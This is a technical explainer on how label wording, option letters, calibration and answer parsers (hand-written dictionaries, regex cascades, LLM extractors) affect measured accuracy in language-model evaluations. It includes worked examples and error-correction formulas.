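Which model scores higher depends on the label's name. LLaMA-OA leads by almost 7 points with "toxic", and GPT-3.5 leads by 10 with "derogatory". Both models score highest with "hateful", possibly because it describes the data more accurately than the official name, "offensive". The dataset was built to study racism and sexism, and a post can be offensive without being racist or sexist.

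A thesaurus lists words with related meanings, so some of these substitutions change the question. On a dataset of customer complaints, LLaMA-OA scored 80.1% with "complaint", 82.3% with "grievance" and 55.2% with "discontent". Someone can be discontented without complaining, so a careful person would also label some posts differently. But GPT-3.5's score fell only 7 points with the same substitution, while LLaMA-OA's fell 25, so the difference in meaning can't explain all of LLaMA-OA's drop.

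Accuracy can also overstate the benefit of a new name. On sarcasm detection, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 62.9% with "sarcasm" to 77.8% with "disingenuous" and "genuine". But about 78% of the posts are not sarcastic, so a model that always answered "not sarcastic" would score about the same. Macro-F1, which gives both categories equal weight, rose only from 59.7 to 61.9. "Ironic" was the better replacement, with a lower accuracy of 74.9% but a higher macro-F1 of 67.2.

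Mu and colleagues also combined the answers from all five names. On hate speech, GPT-3.5 scored 71.4% with a majority vote, lower than with "hateful" alone. It scored 75.1% under a stricter rule, which counted a post as offensive only if the model gave that answer to all five prompts. That rule favours the negative category, which contains roughly two thirds of the posts.

### Letters, digits and codes

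Letters and digits avoid the problem of finding a good synonym, because the prompt defines what they stand for. *SALSA* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben Zaken, 2025) compared six ways of labelling the two categories of RTE, a dataset for testing whether one passage implies another. The comparison used Llama 3.3 70B and label-probability scoring.

| Label for "implied" / "not implied" | Accuracy without training | Accuracy after training |
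|---|---|---|
| A / B | 91.3 | 94.5 |
| B / A | 90.2 | 94.2 |
| 0 / 1 | 90.6 | 95.1 |
| 1 / 0 | 89.1 | 94.4 |
| Y / N | 85.5 | 95.4 |
| N / Y | 44.7 | 94.0 |

The scores of the four neutral pairs differ by about 2 points, which is only about six answers on a validation set of about 300 items. The researchers had expected "Y" for "implied" to help because it suggests "yes", but it scored below all the neutral pairs.

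Reversing Y and N lowered accuracy by 41 points, from 85.5% to 44.7%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. If the model had ignored the instruction and kept using Y for "implied", it would have scored around 15%, because its correct answers would have been marked wrong and its wrong answers correct. The actual score is what we would expect if it followed the stated meaning on a little under half of the items and the usual meaning on the rest. Training on the task nearly eliminated the differences, much as it let the earlier models use random words, but this remedy isn't available to someone testing a chat model as it comes.

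Accuracy on MMLU can also change by about 5% when the evaluator replaces (A) with (1) or [A], or adds a space between the option and the answer, according to Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023). A space can matter because many models treat a letter with a space before it as a different token from the letter alone.

Labels also affect whether a model gives a valid answer at all. Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, had two open models check claims against evidence. One version of the prompt asked for a code (A, B or C) and the other for the exact name of the verdict, such as "SUPPORTS". The parser accepted only an exact match. Qwen3-8B almost never failed it, with at most 29 invalid responses in 48,000. Llama-3.1-8B failed much more often, and the better format depended on the dataset:

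| Dataset | Invalid responses with codes | Invalid responses with verdict names |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| FEVEROUS | 9.3% | 5.0% |
| SciFact | 0.6% | 3.9% |

More than 90% of Llama's invalid responses reached the 16-token limit, and many of them gave a verdict and then began to explain it. The table therefore reflects how well the model followed the format more than how well it judged the claims.

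Chen and Li also changed which letter code stood for which verdict, on 64 claims per dataset. Qwen gave the same verdict in 85% to 93% of cases, but Llama did so in 53% to 70%. Some of Llama's changes may be invalid responses rather than new verdicts. Even so, an evaluator who uses letter codes with Llama should try more than one assignment of letters.

### Does the model prefer the letter or the place?

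In a multiple-choice question, option A is normally listed first. A model that chooses A too often may favour either the letter or the first position. An evaluator can separate the two effects by changing the letters while keeping the options in the same order, or by removing the letters.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, attribute models' sensitivity to option order mainly to the option letters. The models they tested gave certain letters more probability before taking the content of the options into account. The models also preferred certain positions, but these preferences were less regular and varied with the model and the task.

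The effect on accuracy depends on where the correct answers are. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and chooses A for everything else. With four options and correct answers spread evenly over the letters, it scores 70%. If every correct answer is A, it scores 100%, and if none is, it scores 60%. To test for bias, evaluators move the correct answer to the same position in every question, run the test, and repeat this for each position. An unbiased model would score about the same each time.

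In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) ran this test on 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They also built NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options, one of them arbitrarily marked correct. Nobody can know the answers, so accuracy should be about 25%. With lettered options and five solved examples in the prompt, every model averaged at least 40%, and some scored above 95%.

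Much of that excess came from the solved examples. When the researchers moved the correct answers to one position, they did so in the examples too, so a model could see five questions in a row with the answer C and then choose C again. Some models cited this pattern in their reasoning. A person might do the same if given a meaningless question after five such examples. The result shows that models can exploit a pattern in the examples, but it does not measure how strongly they prefer a letter when there is no pattern.

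Nowak and colleagues propose replacing the option letters with dashes and asking for the full text of the answer. A small additional model then picks the option whose text is most similar to the response. On NonsenseQA, this lowered the models' median accuracy by 12.5 to 52 points, and several came close to 25%. On five real tests, the variance of accuracy across option orders fell to about a third on average. Because variance is squared, the typical deviation shrank less, for example from 3 points to about 1.7.

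The change in variance differed widely between tests and models. Variance fell to about a tenth of its original level on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, but hardly changed on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose on three of the five tests. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, provides the fairest comparison because there the researchers moved only the answers in the test questions and left the solved examples unchanged. Variance on GPQA fell by about half on average, and 9 of the 13 models became more stable. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the letters, because the new method also changes what the model has to write and how the evaluator reads it.

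On MMLU-Pro, many models scored highest with the options in their published order, whether or not the options had letters. Nowak and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on position. The models may instead have seen the questions in their published order during training, which would produce the same pattern.

### Averaging over option orders

Instead of removing the letters, an evaluator can ask each question several times with the options in different orders. For every option $o$, the evaluator averages the probability that the model gives to its text, whatever letter it has in each order $\pi$:

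$$\bar{P}(o) = \frac{1}{|\Pi|} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} P(o \mid \pi)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of orders used. Take two of the options from the Python question in the first section, "aab" (correct) and "ab", with invented probabilities:

| Order | Probability of A | Probability of B | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = "aab", B = "ab" | 0.70 | 0.30 | "aab" |
| A = "ab", B = "aab" | 0.55 | 0.45 | "ab" |

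The model chooses A in both orders, so its answer changes when the options are swapped. But it gives A a probability of 0.70 when A is the correct option, "aab", and only 0.55 when A is "ab". Averaged over the two orders, "aab" gets (0.70 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.575 and "ab" gets 0.425, so the correct option has the higher average. If only generated text is available, the evaluator can take the option that the model chose most often across the orders.

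Four options have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so testing all of them quickly becomes impractical. Rotating a list of four options takes only four runs to put every option once in each position and under each letter. Rotation leaves most options next to the same neighbours, so it may not remove effects that depend on which option comes just before another. Zheng and colleagues developed PriDe, a method that estimates the model's preference for each letter and separates it from the rest of the prediction. It works without the correct answers and adds very little computation.

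Combining the runs into one answer per question measures something different from averaging the accuracy of the separate runs. In the example, the combined answer is right, while the separate runs are right half the time. Someone who plans to ask each question once needs the average.

### Correcting for a model's preferred label

Models can also be biased toward some ordinary words over others. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-3 on DBPedia, a dataset with 14 equally common topics. GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across all the topics, how often GPT-3 predicted a topic correlated with how often the topic's name appears on the web, with a coefficient of 0.67.

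The order of the labels in the solved examples also affected the results. When three positive reviews came before one negative review, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. The model tended to repeat the most recent label even though the other one was more common. In another prompt, with one negative and one positive example, swapping the two lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

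Zhao and colleagues found that these preferences mostly shift all of a model's probabilities in the same direction. With one sentiment prompt, the model assigned too high a probability to "positive" for almost every review, but the probability was still higher for reviews that were positive. Raising the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%.

They found that cut-off with labelled data. Their method, contextual calibration, estimates the shift without any. The evaluator replaces the test item with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. An unbiased model should split its probability evenly between positive and negative. The evaluator then divides each label's probability for a real item by its probability for the empty input, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

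$$q_l = \frac{p_l / p_l^{\text{empty}}}{\sum_{k} p_k / p_k^{\text{empty}}}$$

Suppose the empty input gives positive 0.7 and negative 0.3, and a review gives positive 0.6 and negative 0.4.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Review | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Review divided by empty input | 0.857 | 1.333 |
| After rescaling | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The correction changes the answer from positive to negative because the model gave "positive" a lower probability with the review than with no review. With two labels, the correction is the same as moving the cut-off, so a review now counts as positive only if the model gives that label a probability above 0.7.

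With the largest GPT-3 model and no solved examples, calibration raised accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on AG's News and from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia. It helped less where the model already did well, and on film reviews with eight examples, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.3%. Calibration changes only $s$, the step in the accuracy formula that turns the model's output into a category, so a gain of 30 points can come from scoring alone.

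The effect of calibration depends on the choice of empty input. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs, which gave 79.0%.

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that "N/A" is not neutral. Calibrating with it left the model GPT-J slightly biased towards the positive category, and a longer run of "N/A" increased the bias. A single random English word worked better. The paper recommends using several random words from the same kind of text as the test items, because a model can also associate a subject area with a particular label.

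In tasks that compare two texts, an evaluator who estimates bias by replacing both with "N/A" makes them identical, so a model may reasonably judge that one implies the other. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports this failure on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. The estimated bias towards "implied" is then partly a correct response to identical texts, and dividing by it pushes real items towards the opposite answer.

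## How does an answer dictionary work, and why is it built by hand?

An answer dictionary searches a response for words and phrases from hand-written lists and returns the category of the match. Two dictionaries with the same phrases can produce different scores if they search for them in a different order.

Suppose a test of moral judgement uses the template "Is this action wrong or not wrong? Action: [item] Answer:". The categories are "wrong" (W) and "not wrong" (N), and a small dictionary might look like this:

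| Category | Phrases |
|---|---|
| W | wrong, immoral, unacceptable |
| N | not wrong, acceptable, fine |

### The search, step by step

Dictionary parsers differ in detail, but a careful one works roughly as follows:

1. Clean the text. Convert it to lower case, remove formatting marks, extra spaces and final punctuation, and cut away anything that is not part of the answer.
2. Try an exact match. If the whole response is now one of the listed phrases, return its category and stop.
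3. Search inside the response, trying longer phrases before shorter ones. Note each phrase found, then blank it out so that a shorter phrase cannot match the same words again.
4. Handle negation. If a word such as "not" or "nothing" reverses a phrase, switch its category.
5. If all the matches belong to one category, return it.
6. If they belong to different categories, apply a rule chosen in advance. The parser can take the first match, take the last match, or reject the response as conflicting.
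7. If there is no match, or the parser has rejected the response, return "no usable answer".

The order in step 3 matters because "not wrong" contains "wrong". A parser that tries "wrong" first and stops at the first match will never return N for "not wrong". Sorting the phrases from longest to shortest prevents this, because a phrase that contains another is always longer.

A similar error can occur with "unacceptable", which contains "acceptable", but here a parser can also avoid it by matching only whole words. Whole-word matching also prevents errors such as finding "fine" in "defined". *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning, accepts an option letter only if it stands alone, because words such as "All" and "Backward" begin with option letters. The parser in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) matches complete numbers, so it does not read "10" as "1". However, whole-word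 matching does not stop a parser from finding "wrong" in "not wrong", because "wrong" is a separate word there.

How the text is cleaned can decide the result. Some programs return the prompt together with the response, and the prompt usually contains every option label. Gan and Mori therefore split the text at "Answer:" and search only what follows the last one. *SEPAL* (2026) describes a parser that first deletes a model's "thinking" block, the reasoning some models write before their visible answer. Cleaning can also remove too much. If it deletes apostrophes, "don't" becomes "dont" and no longer matches a phrase on the list. If it deletes commas, "No, wrong" becomes "no wrong", which is easy to mistake for a negation.

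### Ten responses

The table shows the answers four parsers extract from the same ten responses. The second column gives the item's correct label, and the third gives the answer a human reader would take from the response. A dash means no usable answer.

| Response | Correct | Human reader | Exact match | "Wrong" first | Synonyms, longest first | Two negations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
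| "Wrong." | W | W | W | W | W | W |
| "Not wrong." | N | N | N | W | N | N |
| "This is morally acceptable." | N | N | – | – | N | N |
| "It is unacceptable." | W | W | – | – | W | W |
| "I don't think this is wrong." | N | N | – | W | W | N |
| "Immoral." | W | W | – | – | W | W |
| "There is nothing wrong with this." | N | N | – | W | W | N |
| "Yes, it's wrong." | N | W | – | W | W | W |
| "It depends on the circumstances." | W | – | – | – | – | – |
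| "Fine." | W | N | – | – | N | N |
| **Correct answers** | | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Responses with a category** | | 9 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

The model answered seven of the ten items correctly. It got two wrong ("Yes, it's wrong" and "Fine") and gave no definite answer to one.

Exact matching finds only the two responses that consist solely of a label. It reads both correctly, but the model's score drops from 70% to 20%.

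The next parser searches for "wrong" first. It covers five responses instead of two, but the score falls to 10%. It mislabels "Not wrong", "I don't think this is wrong" and "There is nothing wrong with this" as W. It also labels "Yes, it's wrong" as W, as a human would, but the model's answer to that item was incorrect, so the match doesn't raise the score.

Adding synonyms and sorting by length brings the score to 50%. The two remaining errors come from negations missing from the list. Adding "don't think this is wrong" and "nothing wrong" to the N list makes the parser's answers match the human reader's on all ten responses and brings the score to 70%.

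That last improvement says little about how the dictionary would do on other responses, because its author took the two new phrases from the responses it was about to score. Here are some new ones:

| New response | Human reader | Final dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| "I wouldn't call this wrong." | N | W |
| "This is not acceptable." | W | N |
| "Permissible." | N | – |
| "No, it's wrong." | W | W |

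A more general negation rule would fix the top two, such as reversing any match that has a negating word among the four words before it. This rule also handles both negations in the original ten. But it turns "It's not only wrong but cruel" into N, and if "no" counts as a negating word, it does the same to "No, it's wrong". The author can patch these cases by making an exception for "not only" and stopping the search at commas. There will always be more cases to patch, so the author has to decide when the remaining errors are rare enough to accept.

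### First match, last match or neither

Longer responses often mention both categories as possible answers, although none of the ten responses does. The answer is the last match in "Some people would call this acceptable, but I think it's wrong", but the first match in "It's wrong, although some people would call it acceptable".

The better rule depends mostly on where the prompt leads the model to put its answer. If the prompt asks for reasoning first, the answer usually comes at the end. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes a parser for true-or-false questions that looks for a phrase such as "label: true" and, if it finds none, takes the last "true" or "false" that stands alone. The parser in *SEPAL* also takes the last match, but only among matches of the same strength, so it chooses a clear "final answer" line over a stray letter after it. Its test suite includes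 explanations that mention "yes" or "no" in passing, to check that the parser does not mistake those words for the answer.

A first-match rule suits responses that open with a verdict. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses one for responses to posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. The usual verdicts are YTA ("you're the asshole"), NTA ("not the asshole") and ESH ("everyone sucks here"). The parser converts the first 150 characters of the response to capitals and looks for ESH. If it finds none, it looks for YWTA and YWBTA, which put the verdict in the conditional ("you would be"), and counts them as YTA. It then looks for YTA and NTA and returns whichever comes first.

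An earlier version of this parser checked only the first five characters. Extending the search to 150 catches verdicts that follow a short introduction, but it also searches more text that is not a verdict. The parser would classify "NTA. I considered ESH, but you did nothing wrong" as ESH because it checks for ESH first. The abbreviations also have to match as whole words, because "CONTACT" contains NTA and "FRESH" contains ESH.

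Rejecting every conflict avoids guessing but leaves some responses without a label. It makes most sense when the prompt asks for a single word, because a response that names both categories is probably a hedge or a refusal to choose. With prompts that ask for reasoning, it would discard many clear answers. The choice of rule can change a score substantially. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), three rules for finding the final number in the same set of maths responses produced counts of 1,159, 1,192 and 720 correct answers.

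### Why write the list by hand?

Answer dictionaries are attractive mainly because they are quick to write and run. A person can write a list for two categories in about an hour, and an ordinary computer can then search a million short responses in minutes. The parser also gives the same result every time, and anyone who disagrees with a score can find the phrase responsible in the list.

A dictionary also works without access to a model's probabilities, which was one reason for the approach in a large survey of moral choices. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, a terminally ill mother asks for help to die, and the actions are "I refuse to assist in suicide" and "I assist in suicide". The researchers wanted the probability that a model chooses action $a$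 in scenario $x$, which they define as

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

Here $c(a)$ is the set of all texts that express a preference for action $a$, however they put it. Nobody can write out that set, and many companies did not disclose the probabilities $p(s \mid x)$. The researchers therefore sampled $M$ responses to each question and counted:

$$\hat{p}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\, g(x, s_i) = a \,\big]$$

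The function $g$ is the parser. They note that it could be a set of matching rules, a method that groups similar responses, or another language model. They chose rules applied in several rounds. With six versions of each question and five or ten samples per version, the design requires about 61,000 responses from each model, too many for people to read.

A dictionary is a short, handmade substitute for $c(a)$. Like a parser for multiple-choice questions, $g$ also needs the options as input. Matching them requires care because "assist in suicide" appears in both actions above, so a parser that searched only for those words could not distinguish helping from refusing.

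Writing the list by hand also lets researchers judge responses that nobody foresaw. In *ChatGPT*, Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023) tested the chatbot on 25 tasks soon after its release, usually asking for the answer as a list of permitted labels. It sometimes wrote whole sentences instead, and the researchers extracted those answers manually. They also corrected "negaitiv" to "negative". When the chatbot answered an emotion question with "determination", which was not among the 28 options, they recorded "none" and left the response out of the scoring.

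Letting a program correct the typo would have been risky. The usual method counts how many letters one must add, delete or replace to turn one word into another. "Negaitiv" is two changes away from "negative", but "unacceptable" is also two changes away from "acceptable". A parser that allows two changes would therefore accept the typo but also treat "acceptable" and "unacceptable" as the same word, unless its author added an exception.

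The amount of manual work varied widely between tasks. Kocoń and colleagues corrected fewer than 5% of responses on 16 tasks, but 34.8% on one that required sorting online comments into eight categories of unhealthy conversation. The number of categories does not explain the difference, since emotion recognition with 28 categories needed corrections in 8.7% of responses in one version and at most 0.1% in four others. Different people prepared the prompts for different datasets, so the wording of the prompts may have mattered as much as the task.

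An answer dictionary should record what each response means, so its author should work from the responses without seeing the correct labels. A program that chose phrases to maximize accuracy on labelled examples could count wrong answers as correct. In the ten-response example, it would assign "Fine" to W because the correct label for that item is W. It could also assign "Yes, it's wrong" to N and "It depends" to W. The score would then be 100%, although the model answered only seven items correctly.

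In the fill-in-the-blank classifiers described earlier, the words are part of the classifier, so an evaluator may tune them on training examples. An answer dictionary, however, is part of the measurement, and tuning it to the correct labels changes the measurement to suit the result.

### A list written from one model's responses

Authors usually write a dictionary by reading a sample of responses and noting how the model phrases its answers. If the sample comes from one model, the dictionary will fit that model best.

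Suppose models A and B each choose the right category for 800 of 1,000 items. An evaluator writes a dictionary from A's responses, and it covers 98% of A's responses but only 88% of B's, which more often uses words like "permissible". If the dictionary makes no false matches, misses right and wrong answers equally often, and counts a miss as an error, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{true accuracy}$$

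A scores 78.4% and B scores 70.4%, so the list alone creates an eight-point gap. Even if B answered 860 items correctly, it would score 75.7% and still rank below A.

The evidence on how much this affects real comparisons is indirect, but models do phrase the same answer differently. In an example from Gan and Mori, LLaMA-7B-LoRA answers a Japanese sentiment question with "It's positive", and GPT-3.5-Turbo answers the same question with "It's positive sentiment". A search for "positive" finds both answers, but a list of complete sentences copied from one model's output would miss the other model's answer.

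Nowak and colleagues counted how often each of their extraction patterns matched on MMLU-Pro. They adapted the patterns from the test's own script and tried them in order, starting with the phrase "answer is" and ending with the last sentence of the output. For most models, the first pattern matched more than 95% of outputs. Outputs from the other models more often needed the looser patterns, where errors are more likely. Most of the failures the researchers inspected came from formatting, such as missing spaces, and not from whether the model's answer was correct.

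An evaluator can reduce the problem by sampling responses from every model in the comparison, mixing them and hiding which model wrote each one. Checking the finished list against a fresh sample then shows what it still misses. If the list changes after that, every model's responses need rescoring with the new version, including those that seemed fine before. *SEPAL* reports that the rule for a set of yes-or-no questions was too narrow for answers such as "B: No". The researchers corrected it in the parser that all the methods shared and rescored every saved response it affected. Each results file also records which version of the parser produced it. Fixing the rule only for the model whose low score had drawn attention would have raised that model's score without correcting any similar misses in the other models' responses.

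### Ambiguous words

Some words express a judgement without showing which category it belongs to. "Problematic" may mean wrong or merely complicated. "Understandable" describes a motive, and people often apply it to actions they condemn. "Legal" refers to the law rather than to morality. Adding such words to the dictionary can raise coverage, but each one is a guess about which category the word indicates, and that guess may be right for one model's answers and wrong for another's. Unless the surrounding sentence makes the meaning clear, recording "no usable answer" is more honest.

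"Yes" and "no" are also ambiguous because their meaning depends on the question. "Yes" means W after "Is this wrong?" but N after "Is this acceptable?" An evaluator who tests several prompt templates with one dictionary has to swap these entries whenever a template reverses the question. Otherwise the score can drop sharply under one of the templates, and the drop will look like prompt sensitivity in the model. Renaming a category can cause the same problem. If the prompt offers "grievance" but the dictionary contains only "complaint", the parser will miss answers that repeat the prompt's own label.

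### Other languages

A dictionary's search rules depend on grammar and spelling, so adapting it to another language takes more than translating the phrases. Japanese is written without spaces between words, so whole-word matching based on spaces fails. The label for "positive" in Gan and Mori's test is 積極, and a typical response is 積極です ("It's positive"), with the verb attached directly to the label. Negation also comes after the word it reverses, as in 積極ではない ("It isn't positive"), so a rule that looks for a negating word before the match misses it.

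Gan and Mori's published procedure returns positive if the response contains the word for "positive", negative if it contains only the word for "negative", and "None" if it contains neither. It doesn't check for negation, so a response that means "not positive" counts as positive. A response that mentions both labels also counts as positive, because the procedure looks for that word first.

Polish adjectives change their endings to match the noun, so "negative" can be *negatywny*, *negatywna* or *negatywne*. Searching for the stem *negatywn* finds all three. But *niemoralny* ("immoral") contains *moralny* ("moral"), so a search for *moralny* also finds its opposite, just as a search for "acceptable" finds "unacceptable" in English.

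*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) prompts the model to end its response with a set phrase, which in English is "the answer is (X)". The parser looks for the equivalent phrase in each language and takes the last match. If the phrase is missing, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, extracts the answer instead. Without this backup, a model that omitted the phrase more often in Korean than in English would appear to reason worse in Korean.

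### Patterns combined with a language model

Multiple-choice questions are even harder to handle with a dictionary, because the options change with each question and nobody can list their synonyms in advance. Evaluators therefore search for the wording that introduces the chosen letter. They write these searches as regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters, such as the word "answer" followed by a colon and one letter. A cascade tries several patterns in a fixed order. Many recent cascades also use a model to extract answers from responses that are hard to match.

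Wang and colleagues used such a system to test whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini score the same on their public chat pages as through their APIs, the connections that programmers use. Scores averaged 3.4 points higher through the APIs. Chat pages add formatting, citations and other text, so a parser that handled one kind of output better than the other could have created that gap by itself. To prevent this, the researchers converted all the output to plain text and used the same parser for both.

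For five multiple-choice tests, including ARC and MMLU, their parser first tries these patterns in order, ignoring capitals:

| What the pattern looks for | Example of a match |
|---|---|
| "Answer" or "correct answer", then a letter | "Answer: B" |
| A check-mark emoji before "answer" | "✅ Answer: B" |
| "The answer is", then a letter | "The answer is B" |
| A line with only a letter and a bracket | "B)" |
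| A line that begins with a letter and a full stop | "B. The heart" |

If none of the patterns matches, the parser collects every letter that follows "answer" or "correct" and takes the last one. The researchers presumably added the emoji pattern because they had seen some chatbot write its answers that way, though the pattern above it would already match the same text.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, also reads each response. It is instructed to return one letter if the response clearly selects an option, either by letter or by restating the option's text. It must return NONE if the response refuses, asks for clarification or ranks several options, and it should ignore letters that appear only in explanations of why other options are wrong. If GPT-4o-mini finds an answer, that answer counts, and the patterns serve only as a fallback.

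For BBQ, a test of social bias with three options per question, the order is reversed. The parser tries six patterns, stops at the first match, and sends a response to the extractor only if none fits. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) uses the same order for new versions of the moral scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues. It applies matching rules first, then uses a language model to re-examine the responses that the rules marked as refusals or invalid.

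Trying the patterns first saves money because most responses never reach the extractor, but the extractor can then help only with responses that match no pattern. In the ten-response example, the dictionary without the two negations returns a category for every response except "It depends on the circumstances". Only that response would go to the extractor, which should find no answer either. The parser would still read "There is nothing wrong with this" as W, because a false match ends the search just as a correct one does. An extractor that reads every response could correct this error, but the evaluator would then pay for a model call each time and depend on a model that its owner may change or withdraw.

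The patterns of Wang and colleagues show why rules need testing and why it helps to be able to read them. As printed, the pattern at the top accepts any letter after "answer" and a space, even if the letter begins a longer word, so it would capture the "i" of "is" in "The answer is B". The parser can discard I as impossible on a question with four options, but I is a valid answer on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with up to nine accepted letters. The error probably had little effect, because the extractor's answer takes priority on these tests. However, anyone who copied the patterns without the extractor would get many wrong readings.

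The paper is also inconsistent about what happens when the extractor returns NONE. According to one passage, the response is unusable, but according to another, the system then applies the patterns to it. For a response such as "Answer: C, D, A, B", the extractor should return NONE because a ranking does not choose one option, whereas the patterns would return C. Few responses can have depended on this choice, since the whole system assigned a result to 99.9% of about 102,000 responses, and a hand check of 1,280 of them agreed with it 98.7% of the time.

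## How often do parsers misread an answer?

In published checks, parsers misread from about 1% to more than 20% of responses. The effect on a model's score depends on which responses the parser gets wrong. If the evaluator counts unread responses as errors, failing to read an answer lowers the score only when the answer was right.

### From misreadings to accuracy

Let $a$ be a model's true accuracy, the share of items it answers correctly according to a careful human reader. Let $m$ be the probability that a right answer gets no credit, and $w$ the probability that a wrong answer gets credit. The measured score adds the right answers that get credit, $a(1-m)$, to the wrong answers that get it by mistake, $(1-a)w$:

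$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-m) + (1-a)w$$

Both kinds of parser error raise $m$, because a right answer loses credit whether the parser finds no category or the wrong one. A wrong answer gains credit only if the parser happens to return the correct category. With two categories, every false match on a wrong answer has this effect. With four, a random misreading would have it about a third of the time. Parsing errors therefore tend to lower measured accuracy, unless the evaluator guesses when the parser finds no answer. Nowak and colleagues note that standard multiple-choice evaluations pick a random option in that case. With four options, this credits about a quarter of the wrong answers the parser cannot read.

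Suppose a parser reads model B's answers more reliably than model A's:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy ($a$) | 80% | 76% |
| Right answers not credited ($m$) | 10% | 1% |
| Wrong answers credited ($w$) | 1% | 1% |
| Measured accuracy | 72.2% | 75.5% |

Model A's true accuracy is four points higher than Model B's, but its measured accuracy is three points lower. With B's error rates fixed, A scores below B once A's $m$ exceeds about 6%.

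An evaluator who knows $m$ and $w$ can solve the equation for the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - w}{1 - m - w}$$

For model A, this gives (0.722 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.80. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. To estimate the error rates, people label a sample of responses by hand. The evaluator then counts how often the automatic method agrees with those labels, separately for right and wrong answers, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes.

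The accuracy of the correction depends on how well that sample estimates $m$. Suppose the sample contains 160 right answers from model A and the parser fails to credit 16 of them. The estimate of $m$ is 10%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%, which puts A's corrected accuracy between 76% and 85%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when $1-m-w$ is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors in the estimates. It also warns against using one set of error rates for two models. If the evaluator applies the average rates of A and B (5.5% and 1%) to both, A's corrected score is 76.1% and B's is 79.7%, which is still the wrong order. Shared rates cannot correct the order, because subtracting the same number from both scores and dividing both by the same positive number never changes which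 is higher.

### Pattern matching against human readers

Molfese and colleagues compared several parsers with human readers. Eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions in MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions, under four prompt settings. The researchers drew 250 responses from each setting, 1,000 in total. Four doctoral students recorded the option chosen in each response, or that it had no valid answer, without seeing the correct answer or the model's name. All four read the same 200 responses, so the researchers could measure how well people agree.

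The pattern-matching parser tries 18 patterns in order, from "Answer: A" to looser ones such as "is A", and takes the first match. The researchers also tested xFinder-Llama (8 billion parameters) and xFinder-Qwen (500 million), two model-based extractors from the xFinder family by Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024).

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

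Here $p_o$ is the share of responses that two readers read the same way, and $p_e$ is the share expected if they agreed only by chance. The table shows kappa multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement.

| Agreement with human readers | Format required | No format required | Step-by-step reasoning | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 97.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.3 |
| Label probabilities | 94.1 | 74.7 | – | 90.4 |
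| xFinder-Llama | 98.4 | 95.8 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| xFinder-Qwen | 98.4 | 94.8 | 90.3 | 97.3 |
| Another human reader | 98.7 | 98.2 | 97.0 | 100.0 |

If the four letters are about equally common, $p_e$ is about 25%. A kappa of 97.9 then means the patterns and the human readers differ on fewer than 2% of responses, and a kappa of 84.3 means they differ on about 12%. The human readers still agreed almost perfectly with each other on the responses with reasoning, so most of these responses contain an answer that a reader can identify.

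The step-by-step template also included an instruction to finish with "Answer:" and a letter, so asking for a format did not prevent the drop. The readers marked 29 of the 250 responses with reasoning as invalid, compared with 5 of the 250 where the prompt required a format without reasoning. Among the 29 invalid responses, 11 contained conflicting answers, 10 hit the 512-token limit, 7 did not settle on any of the available options, and 1 was a refusal. Whenever a parser returns a letter for an invalid response, its result differs from the readers' label.

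### Easier parsing or better reasoning?

Requiring a fixed format makes answers easier to read but may stop a model from reasoning its way to a better one. The size of this trade-off depends on the parser. The table shows MMLU-Redux accuracy for five of the eight models, with each set of responses scored in two ways:

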